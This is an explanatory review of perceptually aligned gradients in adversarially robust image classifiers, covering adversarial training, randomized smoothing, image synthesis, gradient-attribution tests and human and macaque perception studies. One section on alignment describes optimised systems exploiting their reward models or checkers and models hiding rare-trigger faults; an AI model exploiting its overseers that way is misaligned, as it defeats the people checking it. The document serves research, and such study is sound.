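# Perceptually aligned gradients as evidence that a model's concepts match human ones

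## The claim and the ideas behind it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". For any picture and label, one can calculate how to change every pixel so that the label's score rises fastest. This direction of change is the input gradient, which can be displayed as a picture. For an ordinary classifier, it looks like static. For a classifier trained to withstand deliberate tampering, it often shows outlines or body parts that a person would connect with the label, and researchers call this a perceptually aligned gradient. Images altered to fool the classifier show a similar difference. An image that fools an ordinary classifier looks like a slightly noisy copy of the original, but if the attacker may change enough, one that fools a tamper-resistant classifier can look to a person like the wrong answer the classifier gives.

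Some researchers take the effect as evidence that the hardened classifiers have learned concepts like our own. That would be useful if true, since gradients are cheap to compute and concepts are hard to inspect. It would also suggest trying the same test on language models, where the attack is a text. The inference runs like this:

1. The classifier is robust, meaning that it still gives the right label after an attacker has altered the picture within some limit.
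2. People find its gradients, and the images that do fool it, meaningful.
3. It therefore uses human-like concepts.

Each line is a separate claim and needs its own test. A robustness measurement is valid only for the attacks that researchers ran. A researcher's glance at a figure is only weak evidence that the images look meaningful to human viewers. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cautioned that claims of human alignment for robust vision models rested mostly on visualisations. The "therefore" is the riskiest step, because a picture can look right to a person for reasons that have little to do with how the classifier sorts pictures in general.

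### Attacks, limits and robust training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A digital picture stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255, and the most common rule lets the attacker change every value by up to a fixed amount. Under a limit of 8/255, a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. That is a change of about three per cent of the full range in either direction, which people often fail to notice. The largest change to any single value is called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Another rule limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026)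 gives 8/255 as the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

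$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's adjustable weights, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $S$ the set of allowed changes, for instance all those within 8/255. The loss $L$ measures how badly the network does on the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimise the loss under these worst changes, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. They repeatedly take a small step along the gradient to raise the loss, then bring any colour value that has passed the limit back to it.

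Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Since no one can try every change, researchers run several strong attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. One standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training narrows the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy but doesn't close it. The best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46 per cent of pictures correctly under attack in 2017, and one of the networks in the 2026 study reaches 71 per cent. On ImageNet, the strongest of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues chose for close study falls from 79.7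 per cent on unaltered pictures to 62.3 per cent under attack at 4/255.

Randomized smoothing is another route to robustness, and it works by averaging. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, define the smoothed network as

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

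The method averages the base network $f$'s scores over many copies of the picture, each with random noise of strength $\sigma$ added. More noise makes the result more robust but less accurate. The method's appeal is that one can calculate from the averaged scores an $\ell_2$ distance within which no change to the picture will alter the answer. Adversarial training of a large network provides no such guarantee.

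### From shared indifference to shared concepts

Mądry and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that models were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that adversarial training should bring a classifier closer to human vision. The training teaches the classifier to ignore every change in the set $S$, which researchers choose so that people ignore those changes too. A robust classifier therefore ignores many changes that people also ignore but that affect an ordinary classifier. Tsipras and colleagues offered pictures of gradients in support and called the experiments exploratory. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, went further and described robust training as a way of inducing a "human prior",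 a built-in preference for features that people would find meaningful.

The argument supports the claim that a robust model's concepts are closer to human ones, but not that they are the same. Reznik and colleagues explain that robust training constrains a classifier only in small neighbourhoods around natural images and gives no direct guidance about where category boundaries should lie beyond them. The images within 8/255 of a photograph of a dog are all near-copies of that photograph, and nothing in the min-max formula refers to a drawing of a dog or to a creature halfway between a dog and a lion. A defender can answer that no network could stay stable around so many photographs without learning something general, and that the legible images which appear far outside the training limit are evidence of this learning. That answer relies on an assumption about how networks generalise, and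 most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

Researchers still build on the claim. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) presents a method for showing how a picture would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. The method relies on adversarially trained networks because their gradients are supposed to fit human perception. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes a more divided literature, in which some work links robustness to human-like representations and other work finds that robust models still make different mistakes from people.

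### One name for three effects

Part of the confusion comes from the term "perceptually aligned gradients". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers have used it for several related effects, which are not equally strong evidence that a model's concepts match human ones.

In the plainest sense of perceptual alignment, the gradient highlights relevant features. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the large gradient values fall on the bird and not on the branches behind it. This property is local, since it concerns tiny changes to one natural photograph, and robust training was designed to control how the model responds to such changes.

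Kaur and colleagues, who coined the term, applied it to image synthesis. The procedure starts from any picture, takes a small step along the gradient of the "dog" score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times. With a robust classifier, something resembling a dog emerges, whereas an ordinary one only makes the picture grainy. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this procedure to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and sharpen blurry images, using only a classifier. Kaur and colleagues let the picture move an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 40 from its starting point, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had trained their ImageNet models against changes of at most 1. Synthesis is therefore the more interesting evidence about concepts, because it tests the model on changes that training did not directly cover.

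The remaining effect involves no retraining at all. *SmoothGrad* (2017) is a method for cleaning up gradient pictures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lays it out in three steps: add random noise to copies of the input, compute the gradient for each copy, and average. Noise in the gradients cancels while the main signal stays, so the map comes out sharper. The link to robustness is a line of calculus. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

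$$\nabla_x \hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

Apart from adjustments for display, a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is thus the plain gradient of the network's smoothed version, which is a robust classifier. This fits the general pattern that robust classifiers have clear gradients, but it complicates the inference to concepts, because smoothing doesn't change the network's weights. If a clear gradient proved that a network had learned human-like concepts, we could give a finished network those concepts just by averaging its outputs. One can avoid this conclusion by using "concept" to mean how the averaged system sorts pictures, rather than something stored in the network, so the inference needs a clear definition of the word.

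### What it would mean for concepts to match

The weakest meaning of a match is **same labels on ordinary inputs**, measured by how often a classifier and a person agree on the same everyday photographs. Benchmarks measure something close to this, and the CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy and no robustness easily meets this standard.

A stricter meaning is **same category boundaries on unusual inputs**. Salvatore and colleagues make it precise by treating a network's concept of a class $c$ as a set, namely every possible image that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

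$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to the class. The human concept is the corresponding set of images that people would confidently call a cat. The concepts match if the two sets coincide, including on images that no camera would ever take. For ordinary networks they are nowhere near coinciding, since random samples from the network's "cat" set look like noise. Everyday photographs are a poor test of this kind of match because nearly all systems agree on them. Researchers have to go looking for inputs on which people and models might part.

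The third meaning is **same similarity structure inside**. A network turns each picture into a long list of internal numbers before scoring it, and two pictures with similar lists are close together for that network. Psychologists recover a comparable ordering in people by asking them for similarity judgments. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the term representational alignment for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. It notes that object recognition models that perform better often align worse with human judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on this kind of alignment, while training data and training objective mattered much more. Networks represented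 food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects badly, so a single verdict on whether a model "has human concepts" may be too coarse.

Gradients are mainly evidence about the boundaries of a network's concepts. They show how a class score changes as the picture changes, and so which pictures would score higher as examples of that class. They don't directly show whether the network represents wolves as more similar to dogs than to trucks.

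### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A common method uses a learned concept as a target. One model learns from human ratings what a good answer looks like, and developers then train another system to produce answers that the first model scores highly. If the learned concept matches the human one only on ordinary answers, this training can produce bad answers that score highly. The concept therefore has to stay accurate even on the unusual answers that optimisation can find. Image synthesis is a small case of the same problem, with results that people can see. Researchers raise an image's "dog" score as far as possible and check whether a dog appears.

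The research nonprofit FAR.AI developed the worry in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It distinguished a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it, and argued that many alignment schemes fail if the main system can exploit its helper. It rated the risk high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the main system is trained to get a high score from the helper. It rated the risk low to medium for imitation of human examples, because that training only rewards matching the data. The evidence included reward models that gave high scores to gibberish text, and a superhuman Go program that lost 97 per cent of its games to an opponent trained with less than 14 per cent of its computing power. FAR.AI's openly subjective guess was a 20 per cent chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative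 AI arrives, a 45 per cent chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance of never solving it.

The same essay warns that if developers use an interpretability tool to train a model towards human-like representations, the results may look human-like only when examined with that tool, while something undetected determines the output. Adversarial training does not aim at legible gradients, so the warning applies less to the original observation, but it applies fully once somebody trains for legibility.

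Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli treat image attacks as a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. People can tell a cat from a dog but can't write down the rule, so engineers convey it through examples, much as they try to convey values and preferences. This works very well on average. Failures are so rare among random inputs that ordinary testing misses them, but there are so many in total that anyone who searches will find one. Salvatore and colleagues caution that the image problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of work, and that good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be harder still. The comparison is limited because people mostly agree on what a cat is but agree much less on what a good answer is, so a fix for vision would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved.

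Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, values attacks for another reason. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that studying attacks and studying interpretability are "inextricably connected". More robust networks are more interpretable, he said, and vice versa. Interpretability tools help people design attacks, and a working attack shows that the tool revealed something real. Attacks can also be interpretability tools themselves. He thinks methods that work on a model's internals are especially suited to dealing with faults that normal testing would miss, such as a model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears in its input.

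None of this requires the model's concepts to match ours. Suppose that changing a picture to raise a classifier's "ship" score adds waves to it. A person can understand that change at once, even though it reveals that the classifier's concept of a ship differs from ours by mistakenly including water.

Casper also described an experiment that makes it harder to interpret networks in human terms. Researchers altered images slightly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images did meaningfully well on unaltered images with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained faint patterns that carried real information about the classes but that people cannot see. If robust training works by removing such patterns, it would make gradients easier to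 read whether or not the network organises what is left as a person would.

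## What robust image classifiers' gradients and attack images look like

Most of the early evidence consists of figures that researchers judged by eye. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's thousand classes into a few broad kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and insects. On each dataset, they compared an ordinary network with adversarially trained ones. They computed the gradient of the loss for every pixel of test pictures and displayed it as an image, in which strong values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the answer most. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients showed no visible pattern.

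Tsipras and colleagues then ran attacks far beyond the training limits. On CIFAR-10 they allowed an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.7, fifteen times the training limit, and on Restricted ImageNet they allowed forty times the limit. Many of the robust networks' attack images could pass for pictures of the wrong class, unlike those of the ordinary networks, and blending gradually from the original to the attack image gave fairly plausible pictures in between. As they point out, changes this large can really turn one class into another, so a network that calls the altered picture a cat may be right.

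Some defences only seem to work, because they leave the network with gradients that are useless to attackers, which researchers call gradient masking. The figures also make it less likely that masking explains why these robust networks resist attack, since following their gradients turns an image into a picture of another class.

### Building a picture from a label

Santurkar and colleagues turned the same kind of attack into a way of making pictures. To make one of class $y$, their program does the following:

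1. It draws a start image $x_0$. The researchers fit a normal distribution to the training photographs of the class and sample from it, which gives a coarse wash of the colours typical of that class.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for the target label $y$ at the current picture.
3. It moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, which makes the network more confident in the label.
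4. If the picture now lies further than a set distance $\varepsilon$ from $x_0$, it pulls the picture back to that distance. This is the projection.
5. It returns to the second step with the new picture.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the step size, each round is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\|x - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\left(x_k - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\right)$$

For ImageNet they ran 60 rounds with $\varepsilon = 40$, on a network they had trained against changes of at most 3. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs of this resolution. The program can therefore change a photograph by up to a little under a third of the typical distance between two photographs.

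Repeatedly changing an image to raise a robust network's confidence in a label produces recognisable animals and objects. Santurkar and colleagues showed random samples of these images. The same process also raises an ordinary network's confidence, but *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the resulting changes as imperceptible and meaningless.

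Santurkar and colleagues rated their pictures with two automatic scores, which ranked them differently against those of BigGAN, a leading image generator in 2019. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the pictures with high confidence. On ImageNet their method scored 259 and BigGAN 233, while real photographs scored about 332. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far a set of pictures differs from real ones, so lower is better, and there BigGAN scored 7.4 and their method 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues sensibly explain that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too and so inflate a score that relies on a classifier's confidence. That confidence is therefore poor evidence that a picture makes sense to a person.

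The network behind the ImageNet samples can generate convincing pictures of a class, but it classifies only 45 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. This weakens the inference from good pictures to human-like concepts. Agreement on everyday pictures is the weakest test of a concept match, and this network fails it, though many ordinary networks pass.

Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. This worked with a network trained under an $\ell_2$ limit, which added or removed stripes. It failed to turn zebras into horses with a network trained under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which seemed to have linked "horse" with blue sky. Like the waves that might raise a "ship" score, blue sky is a feature people can recognize, but using it to identify horses shows that the network's concept is mistaken. Santurkar and colleagues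 blame the narrow task, since a network can separate just two classes by their backgrounds, and they expect richer datasets to help.

Dedicated generators now make much better pictures than a classifier can alone, but researchers still use robust classifiers to guide those generators. A diffusion model, for instance, makes a picture by removing noise in steps, and at each step a classifier's gradient can push the picture towards a chosen class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains its guiding classifier because the resulting gradients are expected to produce changes that look right to people. This use is decent practical evidence that the effect is reliable. But guidance only requires gradients that point towards typical members of a class, and a network with such gradients could still have category boundaries in odd places.

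### Matching a picture's internal description

Class scores are only the last step of a network's computation. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* looks at the step before, the list of internal numbers $R(x)$ called the representation, and examines whether pictures with similar lists also look similar to people. The test starts with two unrelated pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and alters the first until its list matches that of the second:

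$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(R(x_2),\, R(x_1+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the first picture and $d$ is the straight-line distance between the two lists. For an ordinary network, it is easy to make the lists nearly match while the altered picture still looks almost exactly like $x_1$, even though a person sees $x_1$ and $x_2$ as different things. For a robust network, the altered picture ends up resembling $x_2$. When Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues forced the altered picture to stay close to $x_1$, they could not get the lists to match, even when they allowed changes considerably larger than those in training. The result also held for pictures from classes that the network had never seen, and for structured random patterns.

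That last finding is impressive but ambiguous. Suppose a program represented each picture as a small, blurred copy. Matching two such copies would make the pictures look alike too, as much for unfamiliar classes as for familiar ones, but no one would say that a thumbnail contains concepts. The inversion test shows that robust networks keep much of what a picture looks like, but it is weaker evidence of how they group pictures.

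A second experiment in the same work is harder to explain away like this. Engstrom and colleagues picked a single number in the list and altered a picture to raise that number as far as possible. In robust networks, the same number tended to bring out the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever picture they started from, including noise. The test photographs that most strongly activated that number also contained the feature, so it was not an artefact of the procedure. In ordinary networks the results were mostly meaningless. Earlier researchers had produced better pictures from ordinary networks by adding rules that favour natural-looking results, but then one can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the rules. The robust networks produced recognisable features without such rules. Even if people can name a network's individual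 features, its categories may still differ from human ones, since it could combine stripes and limbs in ways that no person does.

### The same effect without adversarial training

All of these results came from adversarially trained networks. Kaur and colleagues repeated the synthesis with randomized smoothing, in which the classifier averages a network's scores over noisy copies of the picture, and again produced recognisable objects. They used an ImageNet network, estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies, and otherwise followed Santurkar and colleagues closely. Their result suggests that the effect is not specific to adversarial training.

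With strong noise, the procedure tended to produce one whole instance of the target class, whereas weak noise led it to scatter fragments of the class around the picture. Even the better results were often incoherent. A synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. A person would recognise the parts at once and still say that the object is wrong, but a viewer asked only to name the class would not register that fault.

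Kaur and colleagues suggested that legible gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. Two methods are a small sample for a general claim. They also trained the underlying network on noisy images in their main experiments, so these do not isolate the effect of averaging. Still, the finding shifted attention from one training procedure to robustness itself, which most later explanations of the effect have focused on.

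### Whether the gradient marks what decides the answer

A gradient can look sensible without showing what the network relies on. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) recounts earlier checks of popular methods for making clearer maps from gradients. Several of these methods gave much the same map after researchers had scrambled the network or the labels, so the maps looked good mainly because of the image rather than the network. Plain gradients passed those checks, but the checks did not establish whether the largest gradient values fall on the pixels that distinguish one class from another.

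Shah and colleagues built a test for this. They rank a picture's pixels by the size of the gradient, and make one copy of the whole data set that keeps only the top-ranked pixels and another that keeps only the bottom-ranked ones. Then they train a fresh network on each copy and compare:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% - \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%$$

A positive number means that the gradient picked out useful pixels, and random rankings give zero on average. For the ordinary image networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the number was negative whenever they kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were worse for recognising the object than those with the smallest. Robust versions of the same networks scored positive, and the gap grew as the training limit rose. A small ordinary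 network trained on photographs of house numbers also scored positive, but its robust counterpart scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher when they kept a tenth of the pixels.

One possible weakness of the measure is that a fresh network can learn from the outline of the remaining pixels as well as from their colours, and a legible gradient leaves a legible outline. Shah and colleagues therefore also made BlockMNIST, a data set in which they knew beforehand which part of each picture determined the class. One half of each picture contains that part, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other half contains a meaningless square pattern. The halves are stacked in random order. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless half changed almost none of their answers. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while the robust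 networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

The cause appears to be what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, where the gradient for one picture also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients marked only the digit. They also proved a version of this for a simplified data set and a very wide network with one hidden layer, where an optimal ordinary classifier can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might occur and zero gradients elsewhere.

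The BlockMNIST result is the best evidence from these early studies that a robust network's gradients can indicate what it uses in a particular picture. Ordinary and robust networks both based their answers on the digit, as a person would, but only the robust networks' gradients showed this. A messy gradient therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on the wrong half of the picture, although the contrast between the two kinds of network is commonly read that way. Some of that contrast may come from how well the gradients reflect what the networks use, rather than from what the networks have learned.

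### What people report seeing

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* called for a rigorous definition of human alignment that goes beyond inspecting figures. Gaziv and colleagues, neuroscientists at MIT, ran an experiment with human viewers. They used four ResNet50 networks that differed only in robustness. One was an ordinary network, and the other three had been trained against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1, 3 and 10. They used each network to guide changes to photographs of animals, then showed the altered photographs to 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose among nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

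Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30 in most tests. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for every colour value, so a viewer can usually tell that the picture has been altered. They chose 30 because random noise of this size has little effect on how people categorise a picture. Changes of this size guided by the network trained at 3 led people to abandon the original category in about 90 per cent of reports, while those guided by the ordinary network had a very weak effect.

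Trials that steered pictures toward a particular label give stronger evidence, because a picture can lose its original category simply by becoming a mess. In these trials, people chose the target label about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing. Changes guided by the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target class, as long as the total change stayed within 30. The effect did not depend on familiar starting pictures, since people chose the target label 51 per cent of the time for animal pictures from other sources and 55 per cent of the time for miscellaneous pictures from the internet.

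Viewers chose the intended class most often, 70 per cent of the time, when the starting point was pure noise. This figure needs caution, because Gaziv and colleagues say that for some classes the pictures made from noise often failed to look convincing. The viewers had nine buttons and no way to answer "none of these", so a person who saw a vaguely frog-like smear would reasonably press "frog". The percentages show that the alterations carry information about the intended class that people can use, but not that people saw a frog.

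More robustness was not always better. The network trained with a limit of 3 steered people most efficiently, slightly ahead of the one trained with a limit of 10, while the one trained with a limit of 1 did worse than blending in real photographs. Networks trained under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the usual kind in robustness benchmarks, steered people much less well than those trained under an $\ell_2$ limit. If legibility tracks concept match, it does so only for certain kinds and degrees of robustness.

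Gaziv and colleagues also compared people's sensitivity to the altered pictures with that of a second network, which had the same training as the guide but a different random start. Comparing people with the guide itself would have been unfair because the pictures targeted it directly. People needed about twice as large a change as the second network before their answers shifted as much. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

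Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as "wormholes" in human perception, short routes from almost any picture to a very different category. One could also say that the pictures changed a lot and that $\ell_2$ distance measures the change poorly. A random change of size 30 looks like faint static, whereas a directed change of the same size can be concentrated in ears and whiskers. The choice between these readings hardly matters for the question of concepts, because on either one, changing a picture to raise a robust network's confidence in "cat" also makes people more likely to say "cat", which isn't true for an ordinary network.

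These human judgements, collected with a proper control, support the second line of the inference but bear only partly on the third. All the pictures were generated from the network, and people only said whether they agreed that each showed the intended class. A network that recognised only a narrow range of typical cats would do well on this test, which would not reveal the cats it missed. The design also doesn't seek out pictures on which people and the network disagree, and direct comparisons have found that robust networks fall short on such pictures.

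### Mistakes that people share within the usual limit

In the experiments with large changes, the attacker may redraw the animal. Robustness benchmarks allow much smaller changes, which are meant to leave the image in its original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at the usual limit of 8/255, a record at the time, so 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures fooled it. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of all 2,629, and each rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered originals.

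The attacks also affected people, whose accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower on attacked pictures than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Most of these had become ambiguous, with no clear object. In the remaining 39 per cent, which Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network.

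The 39 per cent is a share of only some of the pictures that fooled the network. It comes to about 284 pictures, which is 11 per cent of all those that fooled the network and under 3 per cent of the test set. On the other 89 per cent, most people did not make the network's mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an average person would get 90.46 per cent of the whole attacked test set right, assuming that people make no errors on the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. That implies people correctly labelled about 64 per cent of the pictures that fooled the network. The best robust network of 2024 therefore mostly made errors that people do not, within the limit that defines robustness on CIFAR-10.

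Even within that small limit, some of the deceptive pictures clearly show something else. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that if attacks can make a picture's original label wrong, no classifier should be expected to score 100 per cent on the benchmark. Their network's score rises to 79.49 per cent when they leave out the invalid pictures. Their forecasts for larger networks and data sets also level off near 90 per cent, close to the estimate for humans.

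The study has limits as evidence about concepts. All three human raters belonged to the research team, and a "majority" means only two of them. GPT-4, the fourth rater, got only 44 per cent of these pictures right, yet its answers counted towards a picture's validity. The network gets 6.32 per cent of unaltered test pictures wrong, so roughly 630 of the 2,629 would have been errors without any attack, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard for anyone to recognise. The raters also saw no attack images made on an ordinary network, so we can't tell from the study how much robustness contributed to the shared mistakes. The work of Gaziv and colleagues is a better source for that comparison.

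### Ordinary networks and hurried viewers

Attacks on ordinary networks can have some meaning to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues looked for image changes that fooled ten networks at once, none of them adversarially trained. They placed a filter in front of each network that blurs the picture towards its edges, roughly as the human eye does. They allowed changes of 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which a viewer can see. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

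People make mistakes when they see a picture only briefly, and any added noise might cause more. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included a control in which they turned the alteration upside down before adding it, so that it kept its general texture but no longer lined up with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on the control. Accuracy was also lower on attacked pictures than on the control for 16 of the 24 people who judged spiders and snakes, and for 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage.

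In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attack's target label more often than chance in all three groups. The bias was clear in quick answers but not significant in slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues allowed a larger change per colour value than Gaziv and colleagues did on average, but people with unlimited time still generally saw the original object in the resulting pictures. The main difference with robust networks is that the pictures made on them kept their effect at 800 milliseconds. Bartoldson and colleagues note that extra time may not help a viewer find the original category in such pictures at all.

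Elsayed and colleagues also give a preliminary example in which they took an image of a cat that already looked a little like a dog and altered it with attacks on one to ten networks, none of them robust on its own. The more networks they attacked together, the more dog-like the image became. Requiring an attack to work on many networks seems to filter out changes that exploit the peculiarities of one, leaving changes that make more sense to people. If so, an attack image can be legible partly because of how it was made, and researchers who compare models need to use the same attack on each.

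### Steering neurons in monkeys

The MIT group's 2023 experiment grew partly out of recordings in macaques. Neurons late in the visual pathway were about as sensitive to small, well-chosen image changes as the corresponding units in robust networks, and the networks could predict which changes would affect the neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, the group (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) tried to raise activity at chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, without changing activity at neighbouring sites.

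Each experiment took two days. On the first, the researchers recorded the responses of neural sites, typically ten, to natural pictures. Overnight they fitted a network model of the visual system to those responses and used it to design small alterations to new pictures. On the second day they showed the monkeys the new pictures with and without the alterations. The method worked well over six experiments in three animals. In one test they targeted three sites in turn, and the average increases were 3.5 to 5.4 times the standard deviation of a site's normal responses, enough to exceed its natural range. In tests with more complex targets, the intended effect was about two and a half times as large as the side effects on any one picture. They also got the neurons' activity to trace out the letters of the MIT logo. The effects were consistently less precise than the model predicted, so it still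 differs from the real visual system.

These measurements are of nerve cells, so they don't show what the monkeys saw. The researchers themselves could barely see the alterations. In the same group's 2023 experiment on people, the alterations were plainly visible and changed what people reported. A network can evidently capture enough about high-level vision to strongly affect the neurons involved, using image changes in which a person would recognise nothing. Whether an alteration looks meaningful is therefore an incomplete guide to how well the network used to make it matches a visual system.

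## Why robust training makes gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing are quite different procedures, yet both lead to gradients that people can recognise. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to a property the resulting networks share, which they call off-manifold robustness. Photographs occupy only a thin region, the data manifold, among all possible pictures, most of which look like static. A small change to a photograph of a dog can stay within that region, such as moving an ear a little, or leave it, such as scattering faint specks over the picture. On their account, gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it.

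### Changes along the data and changes off it

Close to any photograph $x$, the manifold is roughly flat, like a small patch of the Earth's surface. Any small change $u$ therefore splits into a part that lies along the patch and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Let $f$ be the network's output for one class. The network is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho_1$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}\le\rho_1$$

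where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random changes. The denominator measures how strongly the output reacts to random noise, and the numerator how strongly it reacts to the off-manifold part of that noise alone.

The gradient splits in the same way. If $\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f$ is the part that lies along the patch, the gradient is on-manifold aligned to degree $\rho_2$ when

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f-\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2}\le\rho_2$$

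This fraction is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

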